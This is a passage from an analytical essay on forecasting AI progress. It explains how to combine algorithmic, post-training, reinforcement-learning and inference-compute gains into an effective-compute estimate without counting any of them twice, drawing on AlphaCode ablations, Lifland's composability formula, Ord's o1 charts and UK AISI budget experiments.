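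| Published gain | Comparator | Entry for a projection from a leading current model |
|---|---|---|
| 21,400x for modern transformers (Gundlach and colleagues) | LSTM, extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1x, or about 2x if the current model is dense |
| About 10x for Orca (Davidson and colleagues) | ChatGPT, from another model family | 1x, unless the developer has a stronger model to act as teacher |
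| More than 3,900x for InstructGPT (Davidson and colleagues) | GPT-3 with a good prompt | 1x, since the current model has had this kind of training |
| 9x or more for chain-of-thought prompting (Davidson and colleagues) | PaLM answering directly | Not comparable, since developers now train models to reason before they answer |
| Falling error rates from reinforcement learning (Tan and colleagues) | The same model before reinforcement learning | Not comparable until someone measures b for the same tests |

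An entry of 1x means that the baseline already includes the gain or that the leading model cannot obtain it. It does not measure how useful the technique was when it was new. A factor marked "not comparable" stays out of the product, and the forecaster can report it beside the total in its original units. If the forecast depends mainly on that factor, the ledger has no meaningful total yet.

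## Finding gains that have been counted twice

A forecaster can measure every gain on the same tasks, from the same baseline and at the same scale, and still overestimate the total by counting one improvement twice. Sometimes two post-training enhancements provide some of the same improvement, so their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. In other cases, the figure for pretraining efficiency already includes post-training gains, and the forecaster counts them again in a separate factor.

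### Six additions to one system

Few papers report what enhancements are worth in combination. A useful exception is *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). For each programming problem, AlphaCode writes many candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits up to ten of the rest. Its developers took the version with 1.1 billion parameters and added six enhancements, keeping each one as they added the next:

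| Latest addition | Solved with 1,000 candidates | Solved with 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Masked language modelling (the model also learns to fill in hidden text) | 6.6% | 20.7% |
| Tempering (training with artificially sharper or smoother predictions) | 7.7% | 21.9% |
| Tags and ratings (labels for a problem's type and difficulty) | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Value conditioning (labels for correct and incorrect solutions) | 10.6% | 23.2% |
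| GOLD (training that favours solutions the model already finds likely) | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| Clustering (grouping programs that behave alike and submitting one per group) | 12.2% | 28.4% |

With 1,000 candidates, the six additions together nearly doubled the solve rate, but three of them lowered it. Two of these drops are small enough to be noise, but the third, from 7.7% to 6.8%, probably isn't, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. With 10,000 candidates or more, every addition helped.

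Clustering helps only when there are many programs to choose from. On average, 0.59% of this model's candidates pass the example tests. With 1,000 candidates, that leaves about six programs, fewer than the ten AlphaCode may submit, so on a typical problem it can submit them all. With a million candidates, about 5,900 pass, and clustering adds 4.2 points. Value conditioning helps more when there are fewer candidates, adding 3.8 points with 1,000 and only 0.8 with a million. It presumably makes each candidate more likely to be right, which matters less when the model has a million attempts.

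Generating more candidates is itself an enhancement, so the same figures show how it combines with the others. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds 12.9 points for the plain model, and the first five additions contribute 5.7 points at 1,000 candidates. These gains sum to 18.6 points, but the combined gain is 17.5, so they overlap slightly. With clustering included, the separate gains sum to 18.4 points and the combined gain is 21.7, so they reinforce each other. If every point corresponds to the same number of OOMs, multiplying the separate CEGs would overstate the total for the first five additions and understate it for all six.

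Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in candidates is worth more than 100x in training compute once the six additions are in place. Because the 100x starts from a system that already has the additions, a forecaster can multiply it by their combined gain of more than 6x, provided that neither gain changes with model size. The 100x would overstate the gain for a model without clustering, since extra candidates help the plain model less (12.9 points against 16.2).

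The steps in a cumulative table always combine to the right total, but they don't measure how much each technique would add alone. Value conditioning might have added less than 3.8 points if AlphaCode's developers had applied GOLD first. Six techniques allow 64 combinations, and the developers report results for seven.

### A formula for overlapping enhancements

Lifland and colleagues had almost no data of this kind when they combined the gains from about twenty enhancements in their March 2024 forecast for SaferAI. They gave each enhancement a "composability", an exponent between 0 and 1 that shrinks the smaller of two gains before they are multiplied. With an exponent of 1 the gains multiply in full, and with 0 the smaller gain adds nothing. For example, they put the combined gain from WebGPT and a similar retrieval method at 9x, and Toolformer's gain at 7x. They gave Toolformer a composability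 of 0.3 because its tools overlap with WebGPT's browser, so the total for tools was 9 × 7^0.3 = 16x instead of 63x.

This procedure produced a total for each of the five types of enhancement. Lifland and colleagues then sorted the totals from the highest, C₀, to the lowest, C₄, and combined them with a constant M:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

They set M to 0.6. In OOMs, the largest total then counts in full, the next at 60%, and the rest at 36%, 22% and 13%. By October 2023 their totals were 169x for data, 161x for solution choice, 45x for prompting, 44x for scaffolding and 16x for tools. Putting these into the formula shows how much depends on M:

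| M | Total gain by October 2023 | Their estimate of growth (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200x | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 5,700x | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 46,000x | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million x | 1.6 |
| 1 (plain multiplication) | 860 million x | none given |

Lifland and colleagues consider any value from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, so this constant alone could put their growth rate anywhere from 4x to 40x a year. They also argue that gains must have a ceiling on some tasks, since no set of enhancements could realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. That caps GPT-2's total gain on that task at less than 4 OOMs. The cap applies to one model and one task, but their central total of 46,000x, or 4.7 OOMs, is above it.

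The formula discounts a type of enhancement if its total is small, whether or not it overlaps with the others. Doubling the total for data would double the overall gain, but doubling the total for tools would raise it by only 9%. Nobody has shown that tools overlap more with other enhancements than data does.

Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 by judgement, and one surprising case made them more optimistic about combining gains. They had expected the LATS scaffold to make the older ReAct scaffold redundant. In their figures for HotpotQA, though, ReAct alone was worth about 4x, LATS alone about 400x, and the two together about 1,800x, slightly more than the 1,600x that multiplying them gives. But Davidson and colleagues' 400x for LATS is a gain over ReAct, not over a plain model. If Lifland and colleagues' 400x comes from the same comparison, the case is poor evidence that the two gains multiply.

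Running costs also limit which enhancements can be combined. Lifland and colleagues wanted to include only enhancements that make a model at most about 100 times as expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS makes it about 80 times as expensive on programming problems, and that a verifier that rates 100 candidates makes it 200 times as expensive. Applying the verifier at every step of LATS might cost 16,000 times as much as a single answer.

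The experiments that Lifland and colleagues call for would be fairly simple, though they warn that practical difficulties may arise. Much of the code is public, and researchers could run one fixed model through a set of benchmarks with different combinations of techniques switched on. Six techniques have 64 possible combinations, but researchers would need only fourteen runs to cover the plain model, each technique alone, all six together, and the full set with each technique removed in turn. If a technique adds ten points alone but removing it from the full set lowers the score by only two points, it overlaps heavily with the rest.

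### Post-training inside the efficiency trend

Gains can also be counted twice across the ledger's columns. Suppose better pretraining multiplies effective compute by a each year and better post-training multiplies it by b. Released models include both gains, so a trend fitted to their benchmark scores at fixed compute gives ab a year. A forecaster who treats this as the pretraining trend and multiplies by b again gets ab². If a and b are both 3, the result is 27x a year instead of 9x, and after four years the total is 81 times too high (1.9 OOMs).

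The overlap may be partial. If post-training multiplies effective compute by b, and the trend already includes a share s of that gain, measured in OOMs, the correct extra factor is b^(1−s). With b = 3 and s = 0.5, that is about 1.7x. Published estimates don't include a value for s, so the forecaster has to judge it from the models used in each estimate.

A trend based on pretraining loss doesn't already include post-training gains. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) relates training compute to how well models predict text, and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. That measure doesn't include instruction tuning or tool use, so adding a separate factor for them doesn't count any gains twice. That factor still has to meet the other conditions for a valid sum, including a common unit.

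In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by contrast, Ho and colleagues start from the scores of released models. They write a model's capability as

capability = k × ln F + q,

where F is training compute, k is the slope and q is the quality of the methods and data. The slopes of the three LLaMA families average 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x across the three families.

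That 6x already includes much of the gain from post-training. Every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Gains from reasoning training therefore raise q just as a better architecture would. But Ho and colleagues left out systems with scaffolds built for one benchmark, so a separate factor for such scaffolds would overlap less with the 6x than a factor for fine-tuning would.

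Their main estimate also excludes distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, as Orca did. The compute figure for such a model leaves out its teacher's compute. Including the distilled models and adding a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, to estimate the slope gave a result of about 5x a year. Distillation thus seems to matter little here, but the comparison covers only known cases of distillation. Companies often do not disclose whether they distilled a model or how much synthetic data (text that other models wrote) they used.

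Distillation can cause another kind of double counting. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP, then distils it into a smaller one that performs equally well with 10^25. The 10x gain is real for the smaller model, but multiplying the company's largest training run by it gives 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, and the company has no model that performs at that level.

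### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest rates come from measuring how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Aaron Scher estimates this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time.

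The answer depends on how one averages the lines. The median slope is 1.21 OOMs a year, or 16x. A weighted mean, in which Scher gave more weight to the more trustworthy lines, is 1.76 OOMs a year, or 57x. Much of the difference comes from one line, which covers seven months of 2025 and falls by 4.5 OOMs a year, or about 30,000x. Without it, the weighted mean would be about 25x. Scher's overall guess for the coming year is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

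These figures include post-training, distillation and synthetic data, so multiplying them by a post-training factor would count those gains again. They also describe followers, who can train on the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is reachable. A forecaster could use 16x to estimate when a smaller company will match today's best model, but not to estimate how quickly the best model will improve.

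Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year covers all of training, including post-training. Epoch notes in its newsletter that the estimates based on benchmarks include some post-training gains but probably reflect mostly pretraining. In the notation above, s is more than 0 for these estimates but may be well below 1.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | What it covers | Separate post-training factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
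| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3x | Pretraining only | Yes, measured from a base model |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6x | Leading released models, without known distilled ones | Only for gains outside the data, such as special scaffolds |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Followers, including distillation and post-training | No |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | All training | No |

MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply a 3x yearly gain from pretraining by a 3x yearly gain from post-training. If they replaced the pretraining figure with Ho and colleagues' 6x and kept the post-training figure, their software total would double from 9x to 18x a year, even though the 6x already includes much of the post-training progress.

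### Bias in the underlying trends

A trend can be inaccurate even if no gain is counted twice. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) criticises the method behind the estimate of 3x a year for pretraining. The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. If developers with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, or less, the method attributes the wrong share of progress to compute.

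An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose capability rises one unit for each OOM of effective compute, and that in a year compute grows by 0.7 OOMs and algorithms improve by 0.5 (3.2x). Capability then rises by 1.2 units. Compare two developers in the same year, one with ten times the compute of the other:

- If the larger developer also has algorithms that are 0.5 OOMs better, its lead is 1.5 units, and an OOM of compute seems to be worth 1.5. Compute growth then seems to explain 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 units, which leaves 0.15 for algorithms. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.1 OOMs, or 1.3x a year.
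- If the smaller developer has the better algorithms, the lead is only 0.5 units. Compute growth seems to explain 0.35 units and leaves 0.85 for algorithms. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.7 OOMs, or 50x a year.

The true rate is 3.2x in both cases. The bias can therefore make published rates too low as well as too high. Epoch AI's newsletter, written by someone who worked on the pretraining study, treats the criticism as serious and reports that growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated. If "nine times slower" means a ninth as many orders of magnitude per year, growth of 3x a year becomes 1.13x.

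Ho and colleagues partly avoid the problem by estimating the slope within families of models that share a recipe. When they instead used every model with known compute, the slope rose from 0.168 to 0.22 and the estimated efficiency gain fell from 6x to 2.7x a year. They expected a fall because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line to all of them attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. The 6x estimate is less affected by this bias, but it depends on just three families.

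### Hardware gains entered as software

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), asks what people are counting when they give such rates. He sorts the improvements into five groups:

- Better learning algorithms, such as new architectures. Apart from the well-tuned transformer itself, he thinks these have been worth less than 10x in total since 2018, or about 30% a year.
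- Techniques that let a model handle much longer texts. He considers them important but cannot put a number on them.
- Optimisations for particular chips and training setups, which save time and money but not FLOP.
- Better data, including work by human experts, synthetic data and distillation.
- Changes that he does not think anyone can properly express as efficiency, including reinforcement learning, tools and the ability to process images.

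Optimisations are easy to count twice. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, and problems with connecting them reduce the speed to 40% of the maximum. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. They might call their work a 1.5x improvement in algorithms. But if the company now has 1.5 times as many chips as before, the new chips and the engineers' work together raised the number of operations by only 1.5x. Counting 1.5x under compute and another 1.5x under algorithms would give 2.25x. The same can happen when a company buys chips that handle less precise numbers faster, and its engineers adapt the training software to use them.

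Byrnes suspects that such cases inflate an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that software and hardware-efficiency improvements were worth about 4x a year. Over seven years that would compound to about 16,000x, which Byrnes does not believe. He admits that he has never trained a language model and may have misunderstood Amodei, who might also think that progress was slower in the past, but the arithmetic of the chip example does not depend on any of this.

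Nanochat, a small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600x saving might be 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimisations and 8x from better data. He chose the numbers to fit the total, so they are not independent evidence. Only the algorithms and data reduced the FLOP required, by 40x or 1.7x a year if his numbers are roughly right. A forecaster who entered the whole 600x as efficiency, alongside growth in training compute, would count the hardware and optimisation gains twice.

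Data is the largest factor in that breakdown, and it is hard to divide cleanly between pretraining and post-training. A company can put synthetic solutions to math problems into pretraining or save them for fine-tuning. If it moves them from fine-tuning to pretraining, the base model improves and the measured gain from post-training shrinks, even if the finished model stays the same. A forecaster who adds the pretraining gain measured after the move to the post-training gain measured before it will count the effect of the solutions twice.

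### Using one estimate for all software

The simplest remedy is to use a single software term, as the AI Futures Project does, with a rate for finished models, such as Epoch AI's 10x. The forecaster then doesn't have to decide where synthetic data belongs or how much two enhancements overlap. This is the best choice for most forecasts of leading models' capabilities, as long as the compute data include all training compute. If the data omit the compute spent on reinforcement learning, its effect looks like software progress, and a forecaster who also adds that compute elsewhere will count that effect twice.

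A combined rate still depends on the benchmarks used to measure it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where post-training has helped most. They also checked whether companies had inflated the results by training for particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that companies report than on others. This difference equals about a fifth of a year's progress and was not statistically significant. The result gives some reassurance about test-specific training, but not about work that no benchmark covers.

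The baseline matters just as much. Ho and colleagues assume the average LLaMA slope in their 6x figure, so a forecaster should use that figure only with a capability curve from the same models.

A combined rate is also unsuitable for some questions. In SaferAI's case of a stolen model, using 10x a year would include gains that only a new training run could provide. Researchers have to measure post-training gains separately here, starting from the stolen model as it is and testing the enhancements together.

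## Accounting for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Davidson and colleagues surveyed post-training in 2023, when it typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining, so a forecaster could count its gains and ignore its compute. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. Reasoning models have since made it unsafe to ignore post-training compute. Reinforcement learning trains them to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The developer runs this training once, but the longer reasoning uses extra compute on every task.

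In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separates the compute used to train the first reasoning models from the compute used to run them. Reinforcement learning added about 1% to the base model's training compute and somewhat improved answers of the same length. Most of the improvement, however, came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which the base model could not have used well. These longer chains meant that running the model took about 30 times as much compute.

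### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

Few developers publish the split for a single model. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares three models in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran:

| Model | Pretraining (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | 5% |
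| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 63% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 80% (estimate) |

Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, describes a case similar to Beam in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). It reports that it scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged base model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining had. For the largest companies there are only aggregate estimates. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis chart of all the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use, in which pretraining falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates, and because the chart covers each company's whole workload, 55% is not the share for any one model.

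As Lambert notes, GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share in FLOP, the unit that a ledger needs. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks, which uses less of their arithmetic capacity than pretraining does. If an hour of reinforcement learning performed half as many operations as an hour of pretraining, Beam's share would drop from 63% to about 46%.

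Even a correct total in FLOP can leave out important differences in how the compute was used. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the budget into generating rollouts (the model's attempts), updating the model and running the system that scores the rollouts. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer rollouts or updates. Wilhelm recommends that researchers publish this division along with the total.

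Extrapolating the rise from 5% to 80% would be a mistake, because a share cannot exceed 100% and theoretical results conflict on where it should settle. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fitted a joint law to small models and found that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls.

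### Entering the same compute twice

Let P be the compute for pretraining, R the compute for reinforcement learning, and r the ratio R/P. Suppose that reinforcement learning makes the model as good as a plain one with m times as much pretraining. The finished model's effective compute is then m × P. But a forecaster who takes raw compute from a database may already have P + R, which is (1 + r) × P. The factor still to apply is

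m / (1 + r).

Multiplying total training compute by the full m counts reinforcement learning compute twice, once as raw compute and again as unhobbling, so the result is too high by a factor of 1 + r. For example, if a developer uses 10^26 FLOP each for pretraining and reinforcement learning and m is 8, effective compute is 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying the combined 2 × 10^26 FLOP by 8 gives 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is twice as high.

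This error would have been only about 5% for DeepSeek R1, but if r is 4, it is a factor of 5, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

The growth rates change too. Ord works through what happens when a developer keeps multiplying reinforcement learning by ten while pretraining stays the same:

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
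|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x |

The first increases in reinforcement learning added very little to the cost of training, so their gains looked like pure software progress. Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold since they began, while at most doubling the total cost of training. A rate of post-training gains measured over those years includes the effect of this scaling. Anyone who projects that rate forward is assuming that compute for reinforcement learning will keep growing just as fast, and should check whether the forecast for raw compute is large enough to supply that growth.

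Leaving reinforcement learning out of effective compute is no better. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its models improved for 18 months through post-training alone. Pretraining loss, the standard measure of a base model, does not measure this progress because, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

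### Counting a running cost as a training gain

If a developer spends T on training, the model performs n tasks, and each task costs c to run, the full cost per task is T/n + c. More use reduces T/n but does not change c. Suppose that training costs $100 million and a year of short answers costs another $100 million. Reinforcement learning then raises the training cost by 1%, or $1 million. If every answer also becomes 30 times as long, the year's running costs rise to $3 billion.

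Suppose a forecaster finds that the reasoning model, with its 30-fold longer answers, matches a plain model with ten times the training compute, and records a 10x gain. That figure holds only for users who pay for all the tokens. It also doesn't measure how many tasks the model can complete. A data centre that could finish 30,000 tasks a day with short answers can finish only 1,000 with long ones, which matters for forecasting how much research AI systems will do. And if the forecaster treats the 10x as a yearly rate, answers would have to become another 30 times as long next year to sustain it.

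Training compute and running compute are not entirely separate, because scaling up pretraining usually also makes a model take more compute to run. If a developer divides a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute evenly between model size and text, the model becomes ten times as large, and running it takes about ten times as much compute per token.

The cost of running a model at a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates the decline at very roughly 5–10x a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three in those eight months.

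Part of the decline comes from turning reasoning into training data. A developer can train a smaller model to imitate a strong model's good chains of thought, using compute once in training to reduce the compute needed for each task. Lambert reports that developers now add reasoning traces even before the main reinforcement learning stage, and that it is unclear whether any base model still lacks much ability to reason in steps. Developers can also train models to use fewer tokens. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, describes how Reflection AI trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens than other models of its size.

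This is a good answer to the claim that longer reasoning permanently raises running costs, at least for abilities that models already have. The newest abilities still tend to be expensive at first. Epoch AI adds that the measured decline may be too steep, since distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Reductions in running costs should be listed separately. Compute used for rollouts and for generating training data should count as training, even though the chips do the same work as when a model serves customers.

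### The exchange rate from Hex

Adding longer reasoning to effective compute requires an exchange rate between inference compute and training compute. Aschenbrenner takes his from Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. In 2021 Jones found that a small Hex program could match a larger one if it used more compute during play, and that 1.2 extra orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute during play could replace 1 extra OOM in training.

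In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner applies this rate to language models. He estimated in 2024 that a model could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens of thought, equivalent to a few minutes of his own work. Using millions of tokens would correspond to months of work and take 4 OOMs more inference compute. If "a similar relationship held in our case", that increase would be equivalent to 3 OOMs of pretraining (4 divided by 1.2 is 3.3, which he rounds to 3), very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

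There are reasons to doubt that the rate found in Hex applies to long research projects. Hex has exact rules and a definite winner, so a program can play out a line of moves and check the result. A model that spends months on a research project has no such check on most of its intermediate steps, and an early mistake can waste all the work that follows. The calculation also requires the rate to stay the same over four orders of magnitude, so more thinking must keep helping throughout that range.

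Other published rates for converting inference compute into training compute give smaller results. Ord cites Jones and Epoch AI for a rate of about 1,000x in inference to 100x in training, or 1.5 OOMs to 1. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's 4 OOMs of inference are worth 2.7 OOMs of training. In the example from *GATE*, 100x in inference is worth 10x in training, so those 4 OOMs are worth 2. The same increase in thinking time could therefore count as anywhere from 100x to about 2,000x in effective compute.

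Aschenbrenner was right that developers would soon teach models to use far more tokens, but this doesn't mean that the extra tokens can replace as much training compute as extra search did in the board game Hex.

### Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts

Ord bases his own exchange rate on language models. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. One shows the score rising with reinforcement-learning compute and the other with inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both are logarithmic and span about two OOMs.

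Over those two OOMs, more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord reads the second slope as half the first, so reinforcement learning would need four OOMs, or 10,000x, to match the gain from 100x more inference. Using the rounded percentages instead gives 3.6 OOMs, or about 4,300x. A later chart for o3 is consistent with Ord's estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs of reinforcement learning.

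By these rates, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about a threefold increase in inference. At 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference to 1 of training, that is equivalent to a 2.2x increase in pretraining, or a third of an order of magnitude. This was worthwhile when the tenfold increase raised the total cost of training by 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and the developer would gain more by spending the money on pretraining.

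If the rates held at every scale, effective compute would grow in proportion to P × R^(1/3), and a developer would get the most from a fixed budget by spending a quarter of it on reinforcement learning. The developers of Beam and Inkling 2 Small spent well over half of their GPU-hours on reinforcement learning. They may be getting better returns than Ord's charts imply, or expect less from further pretraining than the usual trend suggests. They may also want skills that pretraining does not teach.

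Epoch AI gives some support to the idea of better returns. The charts contain few points, and the slope depends on the training method. In one comparison, at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would cut the 10,000x figure to 100x, the same as for inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the cost. The 10,000x figure is best treated as an estimate from two early models on one kind of test.

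One of Ord's premises is also out of date. He wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and concluded that most further gains from reasoning models would have to come from longer reasoning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse OpenAI's figures for how well 13 base models predict unseen code. Since early 2026 the error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't change Ord's exchange rates, but developers can evidently still improve their models through pretraining as well as longer reasoning.

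### Tasks that no inference budget reaches

Eli Lifland raised a more basic objection that applies to any fixed exchange rate. His group's forecasting model treats GPT-5 as a 10,000x increase in effective compute over GPT-4. By Ord's rates, as Lifland understands them, an older model could make up that difference with six orders of magnitude more inference if the difference came entirely from pretraining, or two if it came entirely from reinforcement learning.

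METR's tests of models at different token budgets do not fit either figure. As the budget grows, GPT-4o's time horizon levels off at around ten minutes, while GPT-5's gets above two hours. GPT-5 offers no saving on ten-minute tasks and may cost a little more, but no practical amount of inference would let GPT-4o keep up on two-hour tasks. The exchange rate therefore ranges from about 1x to infinity, depending on how hard the task is. Lifland concedes that this is slightly oversimplified, since a model has some probability of success at every task length, but the curves are far enough apart for the conclusion to hold.

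It also fits Ord's account of why reinforcement learning works. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share a base model, GPT-5's advantage comes largely from what it learned after pretraining, including how to stay on track during long tasks. Epoch AI partly agrees with both men. It says reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any inference budget, and that those tasks usually need long outputs. But a forecaster can't credit longer outputs with a fixed number of orders of magnitude if they are nearly useless to one model and essential to another.

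### Longer reasoning on seven benchmarks

The broadest controlled evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and a run counted as a success if any submission was right. When a model's context filled up, the model summarised its earlier work and then continued.

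The published gains run from the largest budget that evaluators typically use to the new limit. Since some budgets grew much more than others, the last column divides each gain by the number of OOMs:

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
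| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little, but this may be because the budget grew by only 1.4x, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores barely rose with 625 times as many tokens. On the cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving after 50 million tokens on one set of tasks, and three of five were still improving after 100 million tokens on a simulated attack with 32 steps. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, at plus or minus 11 points on only twelve problems.

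The gain from a larger token budget also depends on how the model spends it and what feedback it gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. Splitting the largest budget into ten separate attempts, and counting a success if any of them worked, raised the average score on that exam from 42% to 61%. The same split added only 3 points on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse with it. A multiplier for "10x inference" therefore means little without the rules of the test. Many real tasks provide neither immediate feedback nor a reliable way to pick a correct answer from ten attempts.

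McFadyen and colleagues also compared newer models with older ones on reach (how many tasks a model can solve at least twice in five runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs). Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis and reliability on five. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. If a new model were just an old one with a larger inference budget, the whole gain would be in efficiency. The results look more like Lifland's comparison, with newer models solving tasks on which older ones had stopped improving. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly continued to improve.

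### Stating the inference budget

A forecaster can avoid both accounting errors by testing the reasoning model twice, once with about as many tokens as the base model uses and once with its normal budget. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on pretraining and the same on reinforcement learning. With 1,000 tokens a task, the finished model matches a plain one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With 30,000 tokens, it matches a plain one trained with 10^27 that still uses 1,000. The ledger is then:

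| Line | Entry | Who pays, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, both stages | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | The developer, once |
| Further gain from training, at 1,000 tokens a task | 1.5x | Included in the line above |
| Gain from using 30,000 tokens a task | 3.3x | The user, at every task |

The product is 10^27 FLOP. Multiplying the combined training compute by the full tenfold gain (1 OOM) would give 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That figure would not show that the gain shrinks to about threefold (0.5 OOMs) if answers return to their old length.

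The description of the budget on the last line needs to include the number of tokens per task, the number of attempts, any feedback between them, the method for picking the final answer, and the price on a given date. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores over a range of budgets and comparing generations of models at matched budgets in that range. A forecast should likewise either hold the budget fixed from the baseline to the final year or show its growth on a separate line, together with the chips needed to serve it. If the older model cannot reach the newer one's score at any budget tested, the forecaster has no multiplier to enter and can report the two scores and the budgets instead.

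## Turning the sum into a date

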